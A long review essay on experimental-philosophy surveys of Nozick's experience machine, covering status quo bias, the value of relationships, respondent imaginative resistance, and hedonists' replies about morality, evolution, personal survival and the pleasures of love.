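Weijers (2014), in *Nozick's Experience Machine Is Dead, Long Live the Experience Machine!*, tried to weaken the bias instead of reversing it. In August 2012 he surveyed students in four first-year classes, two in philosophy and two in marketing. Each student read one of seven scenarios. He found no statistically significant difference between the philosophy and marketing students.

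Of the 79 students who read Nozick's 1974 version, 66 chose reality. Weijers then wrote a series of scenarios that gradually departed from it. He also clarified the story, because some people refuse Nozick's machine for reasons that Nozick told them to ignore. In Weijers's versions, respondents read that they have already tried an experience machine and found its experiences unpredictable, remarkable, and far more enjoyable and varied than ordinary life. While inside, they didn't know they were in a machine. They felt as though they were making decisions, striving for goals and sometimes grieving, but they weren't really doing these things.

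Weijers next asked respondents to decide what would be best for a stranger called Boris, on the theory that people judge more coolly when they have nothing to lose. Finally, he changed Boris's past. Boris has just found out that he has spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences took place in the machine. He must now choose one or the other for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. Because Boris has been living both ways, neither option is the status quo.

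| Scenario | Chose the machine | Chose reality | p-value for the change from the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick's version | 16% | 84% | |
| Tidied-up version, for yourself | 34% | 66% | 0.008 |
| The same choice, for a stranger | 52% | 48% | 0.015 |
| A stranger who has lived half his life in a machine | 55% | 45% | 0.457 |

The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least as large as the one observed, in the expected direction, if the change of scenario made no difference. Tidying up the story and swapping yourself for a stranger each moved answers by about 18 percentage points, so neither clearly had the larger effect. Tidying had the larger proportional effect, since it doubled the share who chose the machine. Boris's half-and-half history added about three points. A gap at least that large would occur nearly half the time by chance, so the experiment detected no effect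 of his history.

Tidying up the story addresses concerns other than status quo bias, such as fear of a malfunction. Telling respondents that Boris had already spent half his life in a machine does target the bias, but it had almost no effect, which is awkward for the claim that the bias explains most refusals. Weijers could reply that switching to a stranger had already removed the bias, because respondents have no stake in keeping Boris's life the way it is. That may be right. A survey could test this by telling respondents that they themselves had spent half their lives in a machine and seeing whether that alone made them more willing to choose it.

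But asking people to choose for a stranger changes more than their preference for the familiar. People deciding for themselves may be thinking of a husband or a daughter, or may want to know the truth whether or not it is good for them. When they choose for Boris, they don't share his attachments or his curiosity. They may also choose pleasure for him because it seems safer, just as someone buying a present for a person they have never met tends to choose chocolates over a difficult novel they love themselves. So we can attribute at most 18 points to status quo bias from this step, and its real contribution could be much smaller.

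Other accounts of these experiments give different numbers, partly because Weijers ran an earlier version in 2011. In that run, 75 of 124 students (60%) chose the machine for a stranger with the half-and-half history, compared with 45 of 93 (48%) for an ordinary stranger. The 12-point gap narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). The relevant scenarios differed from the later ones only in saying that people in the machine really did make autonomous decisions. Weijers's 2018 talk slides, *Experience Machine Experiments*, still give 12 points as the effect of neutralising the status quo, which matches the 2011 run rather than the one he published. Together, the two runs are consistent with the half-and-half history having a modest effect or none.

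The reported sample sizes also differ. Rowland says that 82 people judged the half-and-half case, while Weijers gives 77 in his notes. Weijers's figure must be right, because the 54.5% that Rowland reports matches 42 out of 77, and no whole number out of 82 rounds to 54.5%. The 82 seems to be the sample size for the ordinary stranger case.

Weijers thinks his last scenario is the least biased one available, and that it gives no strong evidence for or against mental state theories. This seems about right. A split of 55% to 45% undermines the premise that the vast majority of reasonable people prefer reality. But it also gives hedonists little support, since nearly half the students thought that Boris would be better off with a real life that was much less enjoyable.

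### What you lose by leaving

Basil Smith objected in 2011 that people in De Brigard's stories have good reasons to stay, because leaving would mean losing every relationship they have ever had, their home, and their standing among the people they know. Someone who enters Nozick's machine can go on experiencing the company of their friends and never miss them, whereas someone who leaves De Brigard's machine for an unfamiliar life has to start again among strangers. On Smith's view, it is rational to want to keep these valuable things, so there may be little or no bias to explain.

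Smith tested two versions of the reversed story on a more varied group of people from two countries. In one, those who left the machine would have to start a new life, form new relationships and get used to a new place. In this version, 71% stayed, compared with 59% in De Brigard's similar version. Weijers suspects that Smith's extra emphasis on starting again accounts for most of the difference. In the other version, the people and surroundings from the machine would be recreated outside, so life in reality would be exactly the same as before.

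Weijers accepts that Smith's experiments make some of De Brigard's apparent status quo bias look like a reaction to losing relationships, but he thinks a significant amount of bias would remain. It is hard to tell how much. In the version where everything in the machine is also waiting outside, people lose nothing by leaving, so the freebie problem returns. Even if a high share of them left, that wouldn't show that people who stayed in other versions did so only for their friends.

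Smith made a more general complaint in *Affect, Rationality, and the Experience Machine* (2012). Students filling in a questionnaire are not in the emotional state of someone who really has to choose, so he considers such tests almost worthless. He compares them to studying how people help others, or respond to authority, by asking them to pretend. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that calm respondents may be better judges of value than frightened ones. That is a good reply if the question is which life is better, but a weaker one if the question is what people would do. Smith's complaint doesn't save Nozick's argument, because the philosophers who said that most people would refuse the machine were also only imagining the choice.

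Weijers took up the point about relationships in a new survey, presented in 2018. He recruited adults in the United States online and asked them to imagine being offered a permanent place in an experience machine in 2062. Each machine serves one person, so its user never meets anybody real but enjoys the company of "enhanced versions" of their favourite people. Illness and disability disappear. Respondents had to ignore the effects on everyone else and say what would be best for themselves. Of 140 people, 42% said they should accept.

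Another 101 people read the same story, except that all their family, friends and dependants had accepted places in machines of their own and would be permanently out of contact, whatever the respondent decided. Of this group, 68% said they should accept. With groups of this size, a 26-point gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. It is also larger than the effect of any single step in the 2012 survey.

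Weijers describes the first version as essentially a clean version of Nozick's scenario, and 42% of people accepted, compared with 16% of the students who read Nozick's own wording. But the respondents were different too, so the wording may not explain the whole difference.

The rise to 68% suggests that many people who stay out of the machine do so for the sake of particular people. Weijers goes further and infers from the fall in the share staying out, from 58% to 32%, that losing existing relationships makes reality about half as valuable. But that share doesn't measure how much people value reality, because someone who only just preferred it counts the same as someone who would have given up almost anything for it.

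The addition changed several things besides company. With dependants in machines too, nobody at home needs looking after. Respondents were supposed to ignore this consideration, but people don't always manage to. Everyone whose judgement the respondent trusts has decided that the machine is a good idea. The respondent's familiar life is also over whichever option they choose, so they have much less of a status quo to preserve. Someone who thinks status quo bias explains the original refusals could therefore have predicted the same rise.

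Weijers also looked for traits that predicted people's answers. In the first version, people who were more interested in virtual reality or had felt more depressed in the past week were less likely to stay out of the machine. In the version where everyone else had gone, people who found their relationships supportive and rewarding were more likely to choose the machine, which fits the idea that they wanted their friends back, even as simulations. But Weijers admits that he was looking for any correlation he could find. He tested many traits without correcting for the number of comparisons, and the result for relationships only just reached statistical significance.

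### Whether keeping your friends is a bias

Refusing to trade a husband of thirty years for a slightly more charming stranger doesn't look like an error of judgement. Bostrom and Ord allow that growing attached to a mug may be neither inappropriate nor irrational, and people have better reasons to be attached to their families. If the surveys mostly measure attachments of this kind, it is wrong to call the result a bias.

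In *Intuitive Biases*, Weijers argues that staying out of the machine for your family's sake is a bias, because the machine would supply relationships that felt the same or better and you would never know the difference. But this makes the preference irrational only if how a relationship feels is all that is good about it. Mental state theorists believe this and their opponents deny it, so he can't assume it to explain the refusals away.

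The same article includes a reversed story of his own. You go to a conference on the experience machine and learn that you are in one. Out of curiosity, you take a blue pill and visit reality, which is a little duller than the life you know. Nearly all your friends and relatives either don't exist there or are in machines. Your father exists, but after a few conversations you realise that he isn't the man you know as Dad. A red pill would take you back to the machine and erase your memory of the trip. Weijers reports that far more people choose the machine when he tells them this story than when he tells them Nozick's, though this is his informal impression and he didn't survey them. He welcomes the objection that going back to the people you love is perfectly rational, because if it is rational to prefer the life you experience to a real one, he says, that is great news for hedonists.

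This evidence helps hedonists only to a degree. People who take the red pill seem to care about relationships that exist only in their experience, which suggests that contact with reality matters less to them than Nozick thought. But they may not be after pleasure either. If De Brigard's students stayed in the machine for the sake of their friends when life in Monaco would have been more pleasant, a hedonist has to say that they chose badly, unless they would have been too lonely to enjoy it. A wish to keep the particular people in your life, which is a preference neither for pleasure nor for reality as such, would explain why many people stay out of Nozick's machine, why many stay in De Brigard's, and why they follow their families into machines in the 2018 survey.

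In another talk, *There's No Place Like Home*, Weijers (2019) is less sure that the preference is a bias. He thinks the answer may depend on whether people want their relationships to continue in reality or only in their experience. To separate the two, he imagines that every other person has gone. You can stay in your real, familiar surroundings or enter a machine that simulates your old relationships, and both lives would be equally pleasant. He expects people to choose the simulated company. They would then be giving up reality for no extra pleasure, which is almost the reverse of what Nozick predicted. Weijers had no survey results for this thought experiment.

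De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, restates his case and adds risk aversion to status quo bias as a reason why people refuse. The addition is plausible, because the option that seems riskier depends on the scenario. As Weijers observes, everyone has seen computers crash, so plugging into the machine feels dangerous. But for someone who learns that they have been inside all along, the machine has worked reliably all their life, and reality seems the riskier choice.

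De Brigard's title still claims more than his experiment supports. In the version where students knew nothing about their real lives, 54% chose to leave the machine, which suggests that reality mattered to at least some of them. De Brigard also points to Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment. But these users know that they are online, they can log off, and many of the characters they meet belong to other people. They are much closer to the five friends on their simulated islands than to someone floating alone in Nozick's tank.

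## Survey evidence on whether people value reality for its own sake

In Weijers's last scenario, just over half the students thought that a stranger called Boris should choose the machine, but his life there would have been far more enjoyable. Those students may have valued reality, but less than the extra enjoyment. To find out whether people value reality at all, a survey has to make the real and simulated lives equally enjoyable.

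### Two equally happy lives

In 2017, Rowland surveyed 81 people about a revised version of the story, recruiting them through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In this version, Boris has still spent half his life in a machine, but his most enjoyable experiences were split equally between the machine and reality. The two lives he can now choose between will be equally long and happy. The machine won't break down, and he won't remember choosing. He can't carry on as before, because he will die unless he picks one.

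Of the 81 respondents, 73 said that Boris should choose the real life. Eight chose the machine, but the explanations of seven of them showed that they had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all. Only one person apparently understood the choice and preferred the machine.

45% chose reality for Boris when the machine was much more pleasant, and 90% did when it wasn't. One sample was students and the other was online workers, but the difference in pleasure probably explains much of a gap that wide. Rowland explains it with a view called pleasure-weighted non-hedonism, which holds that living in reality is good for people for its own sake, but pleasure is a greater good than reality or anything else. A life of great pleasure in a machine can therefore be better than a real life with far less. Rowland's example is a person who lives alone in pain,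 achieves nothing, and has no way out except the machine. You can advise that person to plug in and still believe they would be giving up something good.

Rowland finds support for the same view in De Brigard's results. When the alternative was prison, 87% of students stayed in the machine, but only 50% stayed when the alternative was a rich artist's life in Monaco. Pleasure clearly mattered to these students, but hedonism also predicts a gap in that direction, so the gap is no evidence that reality mattered to them too. The Monaco result is awkward for Rowland because half the students turned down a life that was both real and very pleasant.

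The view fits Weijers's results better, though it accounts only for the 55% who chose the machine for Boris. The other 45% turned down a vastly more enjoyable life on his behalf, so they seem to give reality more weight than the view implies. People probably differ in how much pleasure they would want in exchange for giving up reality.

### The missing third answer

Rowland's survey didn't let respondents answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should think. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a glaring mistake. An anonymous referee had raised the point before publication, and Rowland answered it in a footnote. Respondents had to explain their choice in writing, and only one of the 73 who chose reality wrote that it made no difference. Most of them said in some way that reality matters in itself. Rowland adds that people who saw no difference should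 have chosen the two answers about equally often.

That last argument allows a rough estimate of how many people were indifferent. If all eight people who chose the machine were indifferent, and indifferent people split evenly, then about eight of those who chose reality were indifferent too. That makes about 16 people at most, or a fifth of the sample. But the freebie problem undermines the assumption of an even split, because cautious hedonists would all choose "real life", and a sample made up entirely of them could produce Rowland's 90%.

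The written explanations are better evidence, since a cautious hedonist would presumably write something like "just in case". They aren't ideal, because people tend to justify whichever box they have just had to tick. A third box would have been simpler, but the encyclopedia's claim that its omission "severely undermines" the study is too strong. Rowland's respondents favoured reality, and most of them gave the reason that Nozick would have given. The study can't show how much pleasure they would have given up for it.

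In *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, Stevenson (2018) makes a similar complaint about De Brigard's and Weijers's surveys. Respondents couldn't tick a box to say that they didn't know, found the choice difficult, or weren't sure they had chosen correctly. A reviewer pointed out to Stevenson that respondents could have altered the form or used the space for explanations. Some might have, but most people just choose from the options a questionnaire gives them.

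### Weighing pleasure against reality

Stevenson's main claim is that people who accept or refuse the machine are weighing what they would gain against what they would give up, and that philosophers have misread their answers as direct intuitions about which things are good for a person. Stevenson divides well-being into how a person is doing, which is a matter of their experience, and how their life is going, which can depend on other things. A machine can improve one and damage the other, and people who agree that both matter may still disagree about whether the exchange is worth it.

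This would explain why the surveys give such different results. It also means that choosing the machine does not amount to endorsing hedonism. Anyone who weighs reality against pleasure gives reality some weight, so if Stevenson is right about what respondents are doing, most of them already reject hedonism, unless they value reality only as a source of further pleasures.

*The experience machine and the expertise defense* (Löhr, 2019) describes some people who refuse the machine for themselves but would advise a stranger to enter it permanently. The trade-off reading does not easily explain this, because the gains and losses should be much the same for both, unless people count their own families and forget that the stranger may have one.

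It also implies that people should be more willing to enter the machine when real life is miserable. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's experience machine*, tested a short version of the thought experiment, and 29% said they would plug in. Buscicchi's doctoral thesis, *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure* (2021), reports that when they changed the offer so that the machine would save people from a future of almost exclusively unpleasant experiences, only 26% accepted, which was not significantly different. This surprising result is a problem for Rowland as well as for Stevenson, because Rowland's example of the person in pain relies on the opposite judgement.

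The result also makes De Brigard's prison version more informative. In both cases people choose between a machine and a wretched reality, yet 26% would enter the machine to escape that reality, while 87% would stay in the machine to avoid it. The surveys used different people and wording, a prison cell is easier to picture than "unpleasant experiences", and De Brigard's groups were small. But these differences seem unlikely to explain a gap of 61 points, so whether people start inside or outside the machine probably matters a good deal.

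### A pill and a world of pure pleasure

Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with an "experience pill", and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. One explanation is that pills are more familiar than floating in a tank. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives more weight to a different one. The pill changes how people feel but not what they perceive, so it is closer to amphetamines or cocaine than to LSD. Someone who takes it still lives among real people, does real work and knows what is going on. They lose the connection between their feelings and their circumstances, and with a strong enough pill they might enjoy their father's funeral. The choice is therefore between pleasure and feelings that suit the situation, and contact with reality is hardly at stake.

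The increase to 53% suggests, if anything, that people care about contact with the world, since more of them accept the pleasure when they can keep that contact. It doesn't show that most people would trade reality for pleasure. But the pill also removes the electrodes, which could account for some of the increase. A better test would offer a pill that put people into a pleasant dream for the rest of their lives. If far fewer than 53% accepted it, the removal of the electrodes could not fully explain the increase.

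The 47% who turned down the ordinary pill would have kept their friends and their grasp of the facts, so the wish for contact with reality can't easily explain their refusal. Perhaps they want to be sad when something sad happens, or they may just distrust drugs.

Inglis (2021), in *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, raises a different objection, that all these devices offer too much besides pleasure. Nozick's machine gives its users a rich and varied life, in which they may even be able to pursue truth, beauty or philosophy. People who accept it might want those things and care little for pleasure, so even a majority in favour of the machine would not show that most people are open to hedonism. This seems right, and it is another reason for hedonists not to take the 55% who chose the machine for Boris as support for their view.

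In Inglis's own scenario, every sentient being in the world is connected to a machine that produces a constant high like that of heroin and simulates nothing. Inglis asked people at a Chinese university whether this was a good future that we should desire to achieve, and 5.3% said yes. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this was the first experience machine survey at a Chinese university.

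Most respondents rejected the scenario, but it is unclear what they objected to. Inglis connects everyone to a machine so that respondents won't worry about people left outside. According to the encyclopedia, this may backfire, because a question about what everyone should do sounds like a moral question. Respondents may also have found the prospect boring or disgusting, although a user of the machine would feel neither bored nor disgusted. Asking whether a future is good also differs from asking whether a life is good for the person living it.

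Even without these doubts, the survey would have no bearing on the value of reality, because the machine removes conversation, music, thought and surprise along with the real world. A mental state theorist who thinks a varied inner life is good for people, whether or not it corresponds to anything outside the mind, would reject Inglis's future as firmly as Nozick would.

### Respondents who change the story

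Some people who refuse Nozick's machine are responding to a different scenario from the one he described. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that 34% of those who chose reality in Weijers's test of the original version disregarded part of the story, for example by worrying that the machine might not work. Philosophers call this imaginative resistance. Weijers also found signs of an overactive imagination in 10% of the answers in favour of reality, meaning that respondents had exaggerated or added something. The 10% figure is doubtful because it includes people who found the machine "scary or unnatural", and, as the encyclopedia observes, the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for staying out.

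A figure of 34% sounds damaging, but most of the preference for reality survives it. In Weijers's survey, 66 of 79 students chose reality, so about 22 of them had disregarded part of the story. If we leave those 22 out, 44 of the remaining 57 students chose reality, which is 77%. If we assume instead that all 22 would have chosen the machine had they accepted the story as written, 44 of 79 still chose reality, which is 56%. When Weijers tidied up the story to prevent such misunderstandings, about two thirds chose reality, which lies between the two estimates. (Students who chose the machine may have misread the story too, which this calculation ignores.)

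Many answers that break the thought experiment's rules are about other people. One of Weijers's students wrote, "I can't because I have responsibilities to others", although Nozick had said that nobody needed to stay behind for anyone else's sake. Philosophers in Löhr's study wrote that they could not ignore a husband and son, or that a girlfriend would be sad. These are good reasons to stay out of a machine, but they don't concern the person's own well-being.

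Buscicchi suspects moral judgement affects far more answers than these. He draws on three experiments by the psychologist Jay Van Bavel and colleagues, who had people judge the same actions either morally or by how practical or pleasant they were. The moral judgements tended to be faster and more extreme, and people were more willing to apply them to everybody. Buscicchi thinks reactions to the machine share these features, perhaps because plugging in looks self-indulgent.

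But a quick and firm answer need not be a moral one, since most people would decide just as quickly that they don't want to go blind. Van Bavel's participants could also switch between the two kinds of judgement within seconds, which suggests that survey respondents can think about a person's own good when asked to. Weijers and Rowland both asked respondents to ignore the effects on everyone else and say what was best for Boris.

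### Whether philosophers do better

Löhr gave several versions of the machine to philosophers and laypeople to test the "expertise defence" of Nozick, which holds that untrained people make these mistakes and that philosophers, who are trained to take thought experiments on their own terms, should answer more reliably. Of those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople ignored or embellished parts of the story. The philosophers also answered inconsistently across versions, and were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople.

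Research on moral dilemmas supports the same conclusion. *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* (2021), a guest post on the philosophy site Daily Nous, describes an experiment in which a change of framing shifted the judgements of both moral philosophers and laypeople. Laypeople shifted somewhat more, but the difference was not statistically significant. The effect was largest in the best-known scenario, from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, which presents the same choice between two responses to a disease in terms of either lives saved or lives lost.

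Philosophers may also be biased. For decades their textbooks have presented the machine as a refutation of hedonism, so a lecturer who refuses to plug in may be repeating what they have long taught. This removes the best reason for dismissing surveys of laypeople, though it doesn't make philosophers worse judges than anyone else.

### How people rate ordinary lives

Researchers can avoid the experience machine scenario by describing an ordinary life and asking how good it is. Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues did this in two studies in *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (2024). In the first, 1,253 people each read about a man named Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a football player. The researchers varied either how happy he was, how far he had the career he wanted, or how successful he was, and described the other two as going well. Respondents rated how well Richard's life went for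 him, from 1 to 7.

| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | 3.86 | 5.77 | 6.68 |
| Having the career he wanted | 5.59 | 5.56 | 6.55 |
| Professional success | 5.42 | 5.95 | 6.71 |

Happiness made the most difference overall, but nearly all of its advantage was at the lower end. A Richard who felt sad throughout his life scored 1.9 points less than one who felt neither happy nor sad. The equivalent drop was 0.5 for success, and there was none for having the wrong career. The gains from neutral to high were much closer, at 0.9 points for happiness, 1.0 for the desired career and 0.8 for success. Bronsteen and colleagues suggest that happiness may matter most to people who have little of it, though they did not design the study to test this. If so, this bears directly on Nozick's question, which is about adding pleasure to a life that is already reasonably good.

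This study also largely avoids the freebie problem. Each person rated a single life without seeing the others, so nobody could pick the more successful Richard just because his success required no sacrifice. Ratings of his life still rose with his success, even though every version described him as very happy. Respondents may have assumed that a celebrated painter must be happier than an obscure one, despite the description. If not, they were counting something besides happiness towards how well his life went.

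In the second study, another 1,128 people read about lives in which happiness conflicted with one of the other goods. In one story, Jenny teaches ballet in a small town and enjoys her days, but has always wanted to be a famous ballerina in Paris. In another version, she is a famous ballerina in Paris and still wants to be, but feels bad from the time she wakes up until she goes to sleep. Happy characters without the life they wanted averaged 5.57, compared with 3.71 for unhappy characters who had it. Happy characters with little success averaged 5.02, compared with 3.89 for unhappy, successful ones.

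Bronsteen and colleagues admit that these comparisons are only suggestive, because the happy Jenny may be happier than the successful Jenny is successful. They put more trust in a statistical analysis of respondents' ratings of how happy, successful and satisfied each character was. In the stories about success, rated happiness had a standardised effect of 0.57 on judgements of well-being, compared with 0.41 for getting what one wanted and 0.20 for success. People evidently think that several things matter and that happiness matters most.

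However, nobody in these stories is living in an illusion. Jenny really teaches ballet and knows she isn't famous. *Happiness and well-being* (Kneer and Haybron 2024) comes closer to Nozick's question. Bronsteen and colleagues describe an earlier version of the paper, which had four studies. In two of them, participants read about a man who feels cheerful and satisfied because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. Participants rated his life before and after they learned of the deception. The other two studies combined good or bad feelings with good or bad circumstances.

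How the man felt affected the ratings far more than his actual circumstances did, whichever expression the question used. For about two thirds of participants, circumstances made no difference to whether someone was "happy". Circumstances mattered substantially more to whether the person was "doing well" or had a "good life" or an "enviable life", which are closer to what philosophers mean by well-being. Asking whether life in the machine would be happy is therefore likely to make reality look less important than asking whether it would be good.

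These results are closer to pleasure-weighted non-hedonism than to hedonism or Nozick's own view. Most people think that being wrong about your friends makes your life worse, but that feeling miserable makes it much worse. However, the evidence concerns mental states in general. Cheerfulness and life satisfaction are not obviously the same as pleasure, so a mental state theorist who isn't a hedonist can claim at least as much support.

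Professional philosophers have quite different opinions. Bronsteen and colleagues compare their results with a 2020 survey in which 13% of philosophers accepted hedonism, 19% a desire-satisfaction theory and 53% an objective-list theory. In the same survey, 77% said they would not enter the experience machine. Philosophers may react to cases as everyone else does and then reason their way to another conclusion. Some may also have taken "hedonism" to mean that only pleasure counts, a much stronger claim than that pleasure counts most.

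### From opinion to value

Surveys can weaken Nozick's argument more easily than they can support it. A survey can show that people have no overwhelming preference for reality, but even if it found one, that would not show that what people prefer is good for them.

Bronsteen and colleagues discuss one possible link, internalism about well-being, which holds that nothing can be good for a person unless they do or could care about it. Philosophers who reject internalism can ignore public opinion, but they risk counting something as good for people even though nobody cares about it. Internalism gives the surveys some relevance, but less than an opponent of hedonism needs, because it only rules out goods that nobody could care about. Reality easily meets this condition, but so do fame and revenge, and meeting it isn't enough to make something good for a person.

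The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that as virtual reality becomes more familiar, most people might one day stop preferring the real world. It would be strange to conclude from this that contact with reality had been good for people in 1974 but no longer was. The later opinion might be better informed, though, depending on who had changed their minds. The views of people who had spent years with both real and virtual friends, and had found that they missed nothing, would deserve weight. But if people had merely stopped being frightened of the equipment, the change would show only that this fear had caused some of the earlier refusals.

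## How hedonists defend their theory of well-being

Many people who have thought hard about the machine still feel sure that it would not give them the best life. Bramble notes in his review of the debate that even philosophers sympathetic to hedonism have admitted to sharing this intuition, and he cites Ben Bradley, one of the theory's few recent defenders. Hedonists therefore have to explain why the intuition is mistaken or show that it doesn't conflict with their theory.

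### Morality as the source of the intuition

In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that morality distorts our judgement when we compare two lives that feel the same, one real and one in a machine. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises their argument, the real life is morally better because only it contributes something to the world, and people wrongly conclude that it is also better for the person living it.

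People do seem to let their moral judgments affect their judgments of happiness. Buscicchi describes an experiment in which the philosopher Sven Nyholm gave 182 undergraduates descriptions of a doctor called Richard. In one version he treats the wounded in a Red Cross hospital, and in another he carries out executions and experiments in a Nazi death camp. In both, he sometimes enjoys his work, is just as often upset by the suffering around him, and finds what he does deeply fulfilling. On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that Richard was happy was 4.63 for the Red Cross doctor and 3.54 for the Nazi.

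Jonathan Phillips and colleagues found a similar gap when all participants judged the same gay character. Those who thought his life immoral rated his happiness 3.83 on average, while the others rated it 5.02. In both experiments the researchers asked about happiness, and calling someone happy can sound like approval. Participants might have been better at keeping their moral views out of their answers if the researchers had asked how good the man's life was for him.

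Buscicchi thinks philosophers make the same mistake. Feldman imagines a terrorist who enjoys the suffering of children, and critics of hedonism have used cases like this to argue that some pleasures don't add to a person's well-being. But our revulsion may only show that the terrorist is wicked. This reply seems right about the terrorist, but it is less helpful to hedonists in the case of Bill, Lin's man in the machine, who has never wronged or neglected anybody.

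The best answer to de Lazari-Radek and Singer is to compare two lives that don't differ morally. Suppose a castaway spends forty years alone on an island, mapping the stars in a notebook that the sea destroys after her death. Another woman has exactly the same experiences in a machine. Neither helps or harms anyone. If the castaway's life still seems to have gone better, her contribution to the world can't be the reason.

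Kagan's deceived businessman raises the same problem. He may have done as much for his neighbours as a man whose neighbours really liked him, and it is his family and business partner who behave badly. Moral judgements may well lead people to exaggerate the difference between real and simulated lives, but they don't seem to explain all of it.

### Evolution and hidden influences

Roger Crisp, who proposed comparing two whole lives, is a hedonist himself. In *Reasons and the Good* (2006), he suggests that evolution has led us to value truth and achievement. Early humans who valued honesty and genuineness would have been harder to deceive and understood their surroundings better. Those who thought accomplishment mattered in itself would probably have made better hunters, and their companions would have rewarded them with food and status. We are descended from these people and tend to share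 their attitudes.

A useful belief can still be true. Believing in cliffs, for example, helps people survive because there are cliffs. But valuing truth for its own sake would have helped our ancestors just as much even if truth had no value of its own. Crisp's explanation is therefore a debunking one, meaning that it accounts for a belief without assuming that the belief is true. Matthew Silverstein offers another debunking explanation, which appeals to a person's own experience of what leads to happiness rather than to evolution.

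Bramble asks how a desire for truth in your own life would lead to a feeling that truth is good for people in general. A hedonist could reply that people often generalise from their own tastes, as those who love the sea tend to pity anyone who lives inland. This is plausible, but nobody has shown that it explains the intuition about the machine. Bramble adds that he finds the intuition compelling, although he doubts that he wants contact with reality for its own sake. That is only one man's report, and he could have inherited the intuition without the desire.

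His most serious challenge is to say which intuitions an evolutionary explanation does not discredit. Evolution explains our dread of pain at least as easily as our respect for truth. Creatures who thought pain was bad would have avoided injury whether or not pain was bad for them in itself. If an evolutionary explanation discredits the intuition about the machine, it seems also to discredit the intuition that pain is bad, which is where hedonism starts.

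Hedonists can answer that we know a burn is bad from how it feels, not from a hunch. This gives us a reason to believe that pain is bad, even if evolution explains why we believe it. But it gives us no reason to believe that nothing else is bad, which is the part of hedonism that Nozick disputes.

Sharon Hewitt argued in 2009 that we can't treat the judgements drawn out by thought experiments as direct evidence of what is good in itself. People make these judgements before they reflect and can't see where they come from, and reflecting afterwards may not reveal it. Her argument doesn't depend on any particular story about our ancestors.

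But we can't see where our other judgements about well-being come from either, including the judgement that a life of torture would be bad. If this disqualified them, hedonists would have no judgements to support their own theory. It is more reasonable to trust such a judgement until we have a specific reason to doubt it, such as status quo bias. Even then, as Bramble points out, a bias that makes people unwilling to enter the machine may not explain why they think entering it wouldn't be best for a stranger.

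### Whether you would survive the machine

Nozick's argument assumes that plugging in would be best for you if hedonism were true. That assumption would be false if plugging in killed you, since the dead can't enjoy anything. The machine removes your memory of choosing to enter, and perhaps this breaks the continuity of your mind, so that you die and somebody else wakes up in the tank.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes this worry to Bramble, but he raises it only to reject it. He observes that someone could plug you in while you were asleep. You would have made no decision, so the machine would have no memory of one to erase, yet it would still seem that being plugged in was not best for you.

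Christopher Belshaw's version, in *What's Wrong with the Experience Machine?* (2014), is harder to dismiss. The machine is supposed to provide exceptional experiences that feel real. But "you are, as you know, nothing special", Belshaw writes in a passage that Buscicchi quotes, so you would find it odd to be racing up mountains and rivalling Proust. To convince you, the machine would have to change your beliefs about yourself so thoroughly that the person having the experiences might no longer be you.

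Buscicchi replies that Nozick's wording implies that you survive, since Nozick offers the machine to "you" and describes experiences that "you" will have. On this view, Belshaw has broken the rules of the thought experiment, like someone who worries about power cuts. The comparison isn't quite fair, because although we can stipulate that the power stays on, we can't stipulate that a person survives every possible change to their mind. If surviving is incompatible with having the experiences Nozick describes, his wording can't guarantee both.

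Belshaw's objection is easier to answer if the machine provides a more modest experience. A competent amateur violinist could experience playing in a good orchestra without first forgetting who she was, since she would need only to believe that practice had made her good enough. People also accept far stranger things in dreams and are still the same people when they wake. And someone who has been in the machine since birth has no earlier self to lose. Doubts about whether the person survives therefore apply to only some versions of the machine, and hedonists still have to deal with the others.

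### Whether a machine could make you feel loved

Bramble (2016), in *A New Defense of Hedonism about Well-Being*, offers a different argument that hedonism doesn't recommend the machine. He thinks the machine might be unable to supply the full range of the pleasures of love and friendship. People who don't love you tend to get small things wrong. They are too patient or not patient enough, or they miss the moment when you needed cheering up. You may not notice, but your experience is poorer for it. Bramble suspects that a machine with nobody inside it who loves you would fail in the same way.

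Bramble illustrates this with *The Truman Show*, a film about a man whose friends and family are all actors in a television programme about his life. Truman is miserable until he meets a woman who really cares for him, and he is drawn to her at once. This is fiction, so it is weak evidence about real actors. Bramble also says that many people would happily enter a shared machine with their friends, or enter Nozick's machine if they had no friends to leave. He wonders why other people should be such an important part of reality if reality in general is what matters.

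One answer is that people value their friends more than they value the rest of reality, and not only for the pleasure their friends give them. A mother may prefer being with her son to being with a perfect copy of him, even if she expects to enjoy the copy's company just as much.

Bramble also has to show that the missing pleasures are large enough to outweigh everything else the machine could offer. He argues that some pleasures are much greater than introspection suggests. We can fail to notice our own feelings, as when a noisy refrigerator stops and you realise how unpleasant the noise had been. The pleasures of love build up slowly and keep our attention on the other person, so they may be far greater than we notice. He adds that a pleasure contributes to a life as a whole only if it brings something new, and that love offers more novelty than food or sunbathing.

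The refrigerator is a convincing example of an unnoticed feeling. But a hedonist who appeals to unnoticed pleasure can explain almost any apparent counterexample by saying that the life that seems better contains pleasure nobody has detected. Bramble gives some reasons to expect unnoticed pleasure in love, but no way to measure it.

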